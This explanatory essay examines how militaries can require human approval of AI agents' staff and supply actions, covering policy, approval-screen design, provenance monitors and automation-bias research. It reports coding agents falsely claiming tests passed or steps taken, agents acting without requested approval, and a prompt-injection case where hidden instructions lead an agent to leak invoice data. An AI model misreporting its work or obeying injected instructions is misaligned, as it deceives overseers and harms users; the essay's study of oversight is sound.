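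Both Congress and the president want the directive rewritten. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version seems to be public. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems by the same deadline, along with a classified annex.

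NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Requiring human approval before an action would meet that definition, but so would auditing the action afterward.

The House bill would cover not only weapons but also AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, including operational planning systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He noted that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is much harder to see how it reached its answer.

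The bill's wording would probably cover an agent that drafts a brigade's defensive plan. A requisition for track seems too remote from the use of force to be covered. The readiness edit is a less clear case, because a false availability figure can influence a decision to attack, but the maintenance database isn't "intended" for that purpose in the way a planning tool is.

Even for the systems it covers, the bill doesn't list actions that need a signature and mostly leaves that choice to the Pentagon. It calls for approval requirements that vary by category of system, and for ways to let operators intervene or override. The Pentagon would have a year after enactment to write the policy. The Senate committee's text is more specific about supervision, fail-safes and records of how a system selected its targets, according to Liang, who in the summer described its path to final passage as uncertain.

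### Rules for agents so far

No published US agent playbook, service policy or defense authorization act appears to set a general rule on which staff or supply actions by an AI agent need human approval. The Department of War's website describes its Enterprise Agents project as still "building the playbook." In July 2026, *Library*, the public policy list of the department's chief information officer, included a guide to AI cybersecurity but no title about approving agent actions. Some of that office's memos are open only to people with a department access card, so an unpublished rule may exist.

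The 2026 defense authorization act is mainly about evaluating and governing AI systems. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for parts of the act, describes a new team that is to create assessment standards and a process for approving use cases. Approving the use case "update maintenance records" would not settle whether a person must approve the edit to the 12 vehicles' records. The act also set up a committee on future AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee's tasks include a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making," which could eventually lead to a rule requiring a person to approve such edits.

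Army policy concentrates on records and risk assessment. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) requires those who run AI systems to keep prompts and outputs as official records where appropriate. These records can help an investigator reconstruct a mistake, but they don't prevent it. *Army CIO Leonel Garciga Releases Policy Guidance for Generative AI Software* (Cooper, 2026) describes guidance that encourages commands to weigh generative AI's risks and benefits instead of banning it. Cooper's summary mentions approvals for processing sensitive and classified data, but none for individual actions by an agent.

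Software development has the clearest approval rule. According to Harper (2026), *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, an instruction that took effect on September 8 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. The instruction treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input," and developers remain accountable for the code.

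This instruction resembles the test of how large the loss would be, but it applies to code and not to the data the code handles. It would require a person to approve an agent's rewrite of a safety-critical part of the maintenance software, but not the agent's use of that software to mark 12 broken vehicles as ready.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, decides task by task whether AI agents need supervision. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel watch agents do routine work, and a governance board then decides which tasks the agents may do unsupervised. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that all work still had a human in the loop and that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If those check-ins are the main control, an agent could act wrongly hours before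 a human hears about it. The article doesn't give the board's criteria, so other commands can copy only the procedure.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is broader than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI across defence and not only in weapons, so it covers supply software. It requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. These approvals are for projects and systems, so a British unit would still have to decide for itself whether an agent's edit to 12 maintenance records needs a signature.

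## Showing the reviewer what will change

Suppose the brigade requires a signature for the readiness edit, and the maintenance officer's screen then shows "Update 12 records?" above two buttons. She can see how many records the agent would edit, but not which ones or how they would change. She would see the same question if the agent were correcting the spelling of 12 street names.

The change display is the part of an approval screen that shows what will differ if the reviewer approves. A better one would give each vehicle a row. Here are three of the 12:

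| Vehicle | Status now | Status if approved | Source for the new status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-11 | Not mission capable | Mission capable | Mechanic closed the repair job, Monday 08:10 |
| A-14 | Not mission capable | Mission capable | None found; repair job still open |
| B-07 | Not mission capable | Mission capable | Agent's summary only |

Under the rows, the screen shows that reported readiness would rise from 78 to 90 percent, and notes that eight of the 12 vehicles are waiting for track from the agent's own pending requisition. The itemized screen lets the officer see within a minute that the agent is ordering parts for vehicles it proposes to list as repaired, a fault she couldn't find from the short prompt however careful she was.

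### What a display can include

The most literal option is to show the reviewer the raw command that the agent's account will send to the database. The command is exact, but most maintenance officers can't read it, and even programmers can't always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of 290 reports, approval prompts had shown users commands instead of the effects on their files, which is one reason people start approving everything. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the file.

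The officer needs to see both the old and new values to understand the result of the command. If she sees only "A-14: mission capable", she could read it as a description of the vehicle and not realize that the record currently lists it as not mission capable.

Effects on other records and units take more work to show, because the software has to identify what depends on the field. It can easily recalculate the readiness figure, but it needs the staff's list of who reads each field because it can't infer that a commander will plan an attack around 90 available vehicles.

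The display should also link each new value to evidence, preferably the mechanic's entry rather than the agent's description of it. The agent's omissions are the hardest part to show. Software can report that the agent couldn't open a repair log, for example, but if the agent never looked at some vehicles, there is no failed search to report.

*AgentClick* (2026) combines several of these layers for people who supervise agents on a computer. The reviewer sees the proposed command with a plain-language explanation, a list of affected files and a line-by-line comparison, and can open any file to read the change in context.

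### "No change" in a fragmentary order

The U.S. Army's conventions for showing changes to orders long predate approval screens. An operation order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. A fragmentary order keeps all five headings in order but covers only what has changed, according to the Army training task reproduced by Army Study Guide. The staff writes "no change" under any heading whose contents still apply. *FM 3-19.4*, an Army manual for military police, similarly requires written orders that follow spoken ones to state "No change from oral orders" or name the paragraph that differs.

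If the agent's order reroutes the fuel convoy, the new road appears under "Execution" and the other four headings are marked "no change." The convoy commander finds the change in seconds and doesn't have to wonder whether a missing paragraph was unchanged or forgotten.

A fragmentary order leaves out the text that still applies. To know what "no change" means under sustainment, a convoy commander needs the original order and every fragmentary order since. If an earlier one moved the refueling point and he never received it, he will drive to the wrong place.

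Unchanged words can also become wrong. Suppose the sustainment paragraph puts a recovery vehicle at a junction on the old road. The agent hasn't altered that sentence, so marking it "no change" is accurate, but the recovery vehicle will wait on a road the convoy no longer uses.

An agent adds another problem, since it can write "no change" just to fill a heading the format requires. Software should compare the paragraphs and print "no change" only where the text matches. It could also list every other mention of the old road in the order, including the one involving the recovery vehicle. The reviewer should be able to open the whole current order with the changes marked.

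### Prompts in current agent products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products, 59 papers and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent is working, most often for a single command or call to another program. These prompts give the user the least information. By default, the agent Manus and ChatGPT's feature for calling outside services give the user almost no context when asking to allow an action, and the coding agent Claude Code shows the raw text of a command.

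Some products do better for certain kinds of action. Claude Code shows a line-by-line comparison before it edits a file, the coding agent Devin shows a plan before it starts, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary that the user can expand. Wang and colleagues conclude that the most detailed displays accompany the least common kinds of approval.

The survey, published in May 2026, relied on public documentation and counted products rather than prompts. File edits are common for full-time programmers, so they may see many good comparisons. But the survey's results are a bad sign for a brigade that buys a general-purpose agent and connects it to a maintenance database. The agent will probably reach the database by calling another program, and the officer will then get the worst kind of prompt unless someone builds a better one.

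### Computing the display from the action

The easiest way to improve an approval prompt is to have the agent describe what it is about to do. However, the description can differ from the action, and a reviewer who sees only the description cannot tell when it does.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a report had to leave out most actions. The count also includes reading files, which changes nothing, so a report could omit most actions and still mention every edit.

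The false claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log has no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a reliable rate for such claims because the language model they used to check them was too lenient compared with hand coding. They did find that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan. If the brigade's agent planned to look up all 12 repair jobs but skipped five, its summary may well read as though it had looked up all 12.

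It is safer to generate the display from the edit itself. The system applies the proposed edit to a temporary copy of the maintenance record and lists every field that differs from the original. A thirteenth vehicle then appears on the officer's screen even if the agent doesn't mention it. The agent's explanation is still worth showing, labeled as the agent's, because the edit alone doesn't show why it was made.

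Previews work less well for a chain of actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) recommends them for actions that are irreversible or visible to others, and almost all the students who used a general-purpose agent in the study were unhappy that it sent an email without showing it to them first. But the paper also notes that previewing every step may be infeasible when later steps depend on earlier results. If the agent asks one depot for track and turns to a second only if the first has none, a preview of the whole chain can't show exactly what it will ask of the second, so the gate has to stop the agent again before it sends that request.

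### Binding approval to the exact action

An accurate display doesn't help if the system then does something else. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found gaps between the settings users chose and what the agents did. With one permission set to "Needs approval," the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required permission to open Gmail, but its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, opened it freely. Both products may have changed since.

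The system can tie each approval to one exact action. When the officer approves an edit, the system stores a fingerprint of it, a short value computed from the edit's full contents. Just before saving the edit, it computes the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints differ, the approval lapses and the request goes back to the officer. An agent that gets approval for 40 track assemblies can't use that approval to order 400. If the action runs a script, the fingerprint has to cover the code inside it, because someone can change the code without changing the file's name.

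The fingerprint should also cover the old values. If the officer approves the edit at 9:15 and a mechanic records a new fault on A-11 at 9:20, before the system saves the edit, a fingerprint of the agent's proposal alone would still match even though the vehicle's record has changed.

A staff can tie approval to too much data. The readiness figure changes whenever any of the 100 vehicles breaks down, so a fingerprint that included it would keep cancelling approvals needlessly. The brigade could instead bind approval to the 12 rows and their sources, recalculate the readiness figure when saving, and send the request back only if the figure has moved by more than, say, two percentage points.

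### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even an exact display of the pending action can fail to show a fault in the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The user can recognize the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

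This could happen to the brigade without an attacker. Suppose its agent is allowed to close duplicate repair jobs and to propose "mission capable" for any vehicle with no open job. It mistakes 12 real jobs for duplicates, closes them, and then proposes "mission capable" for the 12 vehicles. The vehicles are still broken, but the agent has stayed within its permissions and the officer's screen correctly shows that no repair job is open.

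Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen around the consequence of the pending action. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It also states in one place what the action and the earlier steps will do together, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. It doesn't label the result a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the result with the restriction. For the brigade, the statement might read: "The agent closed these 12 repair jobs at 08:40. This edit would mark the same 12 vehicles ready."

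The statement comes from a monitor that records the agent's actions and never reads the agent's account of them. The monitor keeps a family tree of files. If the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits all of their ancestors:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

*L* is a file's set of ancestors. The rule is cautious, so *L* may include files that the agent read but didn't use. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because a file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file as well. It then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or, if the records are incomplete, unknown. When the action is unknown, the screen shows what is missing from the records.

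The researchers tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four versions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, meaning ones that broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Catch rate | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 45% | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
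| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 57% | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log in time order | 39 of 120 | 68% | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 76% | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the consequence screen approved 37 fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the short description. The log version, which listed all the facts in time order, accounts for 27 of the 37. The benefit of arranging the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

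The consequence screen didn't help when the violation depended on a link across several steps: people approved 7 of 30 such requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than a maintenance officer would see. Every statement on the screen was also accurate.

In practice, the monitor has to infer the statement. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The researchers also let it automatically block actions by agents built on two small open-weight models. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model and from 58 to 7 on the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

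Those results depend on complete records. When records were partial, the monitor caught 64 percent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86 percent, and the agent finished only 77 percent of its legitimate tasks. A brigade that keeps separate logs for maintenance, supply and email would be closer to having partial records. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block the violations it can recognize and send the cases it can't judge to a person, with a note of what is missing. That seems a better use of the maintenance officer's time than having her search every log for violations the software can find.

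### When the agent has already chosen the facts

An officer may still be shown a bad proposal when the display is exact, the approval is bound to the action, and the monitor has found nothing wrong, because the agent decided what to propose and which facts to support it with. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this makes human judgment ineffective where language-model agents combine battlefield data. The agent chooses which sensors to consult, how to read conflicting reports and what to pass on, so it has already made the most important choices by the time a person authorizes a strike.

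Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome.

The argument is about targeting, but it also applies to the fuel convoy. Suppose the agent considered four roads, rejected three and drafted an order for the fourth. The display accurately compares the old road with the new one, but it doesn't show that the agent overlooked an engineer's report about a safer road.

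One response is to show the reviewer data that the agent didn't select. This works fairly well for the readiness edit. The system can pull the mechanics' latest entries for every vehicle in the brigade, including the 88 that the agent left alone. If one of the 88 broke down yesterday and the agent missed it, the officer can see that. But the entries may still be wrong, as the depot's record was when it listed missile fuzes as batteries.

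Nobody can list in advance every fact relevant to the convoy, and someone has to filter whatever comes in. Davidovic similarly argues that people supervising an agent that processes thousands of data streams can't keep up without another AI system, and then the same question arises about that system.

Another approach is to show the reviewer the options that the agent rejected. An officer who knows the area may notice that the agent rejected a road because of a weight limit that engineers have since lifted. But if the agent writes the list, it can omit the best alternative or include only bad ones, which make its own choice look good. It would be better for the staff to supply the list, such as every road that the engineers have classed as passable, and require the agent to give a reason for each one it rejects, so that the reviewer sees a blank if the agent skips one.

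The objection can also apply too broadly. Commanders have always approved plans based on facts their staffs selected, and the police officer in Davidovic's example is human. If approval were empty whenever someone else selected the facts, most approvals in any large organization would be empty. But a commander can question a staff officer and usually hears from several specialists who chose their facts separately. A reviewer with one agent and one screen has much less opportunity to question the selection or compare it with others.

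The objection is strongest for open-ended choices, such as a route or a target, where the reviewer mostly confirms that the proposal is acceptable given what the agent chose to present. It is much weaker for record edits, because the staff can say beforehand what a complete check would include.

### When more detail makes review harder

Independent data and rejected options give reviewers more to read, and people don't always review better with more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work, with 12 participants in each. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants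 noticed. Participants could read the agent's steps, but they found the record long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three condensed displays. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short summary linked to sources, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

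In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77 percent against 73 percent, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 using the ordinary record.

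The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements misled participants. They had based the marks on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check. A display computed from the action would avoid some of these false assurances, but it can't confirm that a search was thorough. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should.

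In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified mistakes that caused visible failures, but when the code looked fine and passed the available checks, they often missed the defect while feeling confident. Many checked the code in ways that would not have exposed the problem.

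This suggests putting conflicts at the top of the officer's screen and most of the supporting detail one click away. A warning such as "A-14: marked ready, repair job open" shows the officer a fault that might otherwise stay hidden. But the software can only flag conflicts that somebody programmed it to look for. An officer who gets used to the warnings may take a screen without any as proof that the vehicles run.

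## Automation bias in the reviewer

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer shows it when she takes a screen without warnings as proof that the vehicles run. This bias undermines the second premise of the argument for a gate, that the reviewer can judge a draft independently of the agent. Even with the mechanics' notes open beside the agent's proposal, she may interpret the notes to fit the proposal.

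Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer commits an error of commission when she follows wrong output. Suppose the agent's order for the fuel convoy gives a travel time of 40 minutes on the new road. She estimates more than an hour from her own map, but approves the order anyway. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software didn't alert her. Suppose the software highlights conflicts within an order, but nobody programmed it to check the list of recipients. The agent leaves out the engineer company working on the new road, the software highlights nothing, and the reviewer doesn't think to check the list herself.

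### When trust is justified

Deferring to a machine is sometimes right, as Kahn's example of the F/A-18 catapult launch shows. Whether trust is justified depends on how often the machine is right compared with the person.

Suppose a yes-or-no question comes up, such as whether a road can carry fuel trucks. The agent is right with probability *a*, the reviewer alone is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, the chance that the agent is right is

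*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If the agent is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 80 percent, the agent is right in 83 percent of their disagreements. A reviewer who defers to it will sometimes approve a bad road, but that alone doesn't make her biased. If the agent is right only 60 percent of the time, it is right in only 27 percent of their disagreements, and deferring to it as often as before would be automation bias. At an approval gate, she can also call the engineers, which is better than choosing between the two answers.

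The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, a reviewer who distrusts an agent's decision to reroute a convoy may send the convoy back to a road with a broken bridge.

Deference to rank and automation bias can look the same in the approval record. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the Army, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people mostly defer to machines because the machines seem knowledgeable, a form of influence organizational theorists call expert power. A colonel in command also has positional power. If he announced the 40-minute figure at a briefing and the agent copied it into the order, the reviewer may approve it to avoid contradicting him. A better map would help if she trusted the agent too much, but it wouldn't make her more willing to contradict the colonel.

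### Early experiments

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before people reviewed drafts written by language models. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article about language models, quotes a 1999 argument by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to "seek out other diagnostic information." On this account, a reviewer can read every line of a draft and still be biased, because having the draft makes her less likely to check other sources.

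Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

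The curve's fall at high background scores is based on few people. The background index ran to about 0.9, but three quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31. The researchers also counted any switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows reliance on AI but not necessarily overreliance.

### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and the course director offered them a tiny amount of extra credit for taking part.

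Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They answered first, then saw the advice, then kept or changed their answer. The AI or human analyst was labelled as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

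| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI gave | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Didn't switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures make the problem look about half as large as it was, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The last row gives the relevant figures for a reviewer facing a faulty draft. They come from a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The 95 percent interval is 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets.

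The cadets' advantage may be larger than the model's estimate. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, and cadets probably started with it more often, since they got 77 percent of their practice rounds right and the public got 52 percent. But 52 percent is barely better than chance, and someone who has just learned that she can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an AI that was supposedly tested extensively. Some of the public's "automation bias" may therefore have been sensible given what they knew.

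The 45.1 and 44.4 percent figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were about equally prone to algorithm aversion. However, if the AI was right in about half of the rounds, then by these counts participants "rejected" its correct advice around nine times out of ten. Most likely, the counts include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. In that case, we can learn little about aversion in either group from the near-identical percentages. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

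It is also unclear how much of the effect was specific to AI advice. Across all rounds, cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human, so they may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. For both groups, the paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does.

The comparison has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The researchers reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed. The study couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets were also students, most of them about 22, with no staff waiting for their signature.

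### From aircraft to drafted orders

A participant in the aircraft experiment had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, so wrong advice visibly conflicted with it. An officer reviewing a drafted order usually has no answer of her own. The first travel time she sees, for example, is the agent's, and if it looks reasonable, nothing prompts her to work out another. An order also contains dozens of claims, any of which could be wrong. But she has more than ten seconds, may know the area well, and can ask the person who planned the operation.

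No published experiment appears to test whether serving officers catch errors in orders that a language model drafted. Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. The earlier military research they cite, by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, is about attitudes to AI.

The closest substitute evidence comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Three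 quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

If 13 to 15 of 20 physicians missed each error, the catch rate was 25 to 35 percent. The invented cost example for the brigade assumed a catch rate of 50 percent for the track requisition. At 30 percent, the benefit of requiring a signature on the requisition would fall from $80 to $48, which is less than the signature's $65 cost.

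The physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies, and they might also have made mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. A researcher has to know how people perform without a draft before blaming it for their mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals with such a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice.

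The largest effect comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A mammogram leaves more room for doubt than a mechanic's note saying that a vehicle has no track, and *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. Reviewers would therefore probably defer more on the convoy's route than on the status of vehicle A-14, provided they can see the note.

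In everyday work, health professionals often don't use AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that adoption was also low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Some of this may be algorithm aversion, but people also have good reasons to ignore a draft, for example if it is too long or the message needs no reply. In New York, the software also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered. A reviewer at a gate can't ignore a draft, because the action will wait until she responds. If she is busy, approving the draft may be the easiest way to get rid of it.

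### The Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it; in semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on a misidentified target. The approval step worked as designed but did not prevent these errors.

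John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, blames the Army more than the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he describes training made up largely of rote drills and a command climate that encouraged operators to trust the system without question. Near misses in the 1991 Gulf War had done little to change this. He had set out the dangers in a 1992 paper, and an officer who investigated the 2003 incidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

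Automation bias only partly explains the loss of the F-18, however. After the Tornado incident, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, which was actually radar interference, a tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18. The director had approved an engagement without realizing it, so the failure involves the first premise, seeing what will change, as much as the second.

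Sources also disagree about what the crews could have known. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defense branch, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation." Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues instead that the crews were in no position to question their sensor data. If so, another source of information would have helped more than greater vigilance, as it would have at the Utah depot where the stock record listed missile fuzes as batteries.

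In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with nearly 300 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had intelligence warnings of an attack, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before.

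The West Point paper presents the Vincennes as a case in which people rejected correct output, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the crew didn't seem to recognize the information. The remedy depends on which account is right. The crew needed more trust in the system if they saw "civilian, climbing" and didn't believe it. But if they never took it in, they needed a better display or less going on around them, and "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for what happened.

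The Navy's training favored human decisions over the machine's and the Army's did the opposite, yet both services shot down aircraft they should have left alone. A brigade therefore can't protect itself just by telling reviewers to be suspicious. When faults are rare, an officer who rejects more edits without knowing which are wrong will mostly reject correct ones.

### Remedies

Asking the reviewer for her own answer before she sees the agent's seems the most natural fix. Everyone in the West Point study answered first, so we can't tell from it whether this helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification, which gives the idea some support. But answering first doesn't fully protect against automation bias. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic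 Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often the same or worse. An unchanged diagnosis may already have been right, and the estimate is extremely uncertain, with an odds ratio of 46 and an interval from 6 to more than 5,800.

A reviewer won't write a whole order just to check an agent's version. But as in a blind count, she could write down a few important facts before opening the draft, such as which road she expects, how long it should take and which units need to know. The software would then highlight any differences and open the evidence, because simply asking whether to keep her answer or accept the agent's would invite her to give in. This takes a minute or two and makes disagreements visible, which an ordinary review doesn't. It won't help her catch errors in facts she has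 no view on or didn't think to write down, such as a radio frequency.

The West Point result gives more support to training, but less than it first appears. The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, and their academy teaches them to work with AI. Yet in the model that predicts who followed wrong advice, belonging to the West Point group made a detectable difference, while AI background did not. The cause might be military training, the kind of student who gets into West Point, or some other difference between the groups.

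*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The 22 who received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations on six cases scored 84.9 percent. Another 22, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3 percent. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations. The training didn't make them immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI advice, and part of the gap could come from losing good advice in three cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that physicians benefit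 more from language models when they also receive AI training, though benefiting from good advice is a different skill from catching bad advice.

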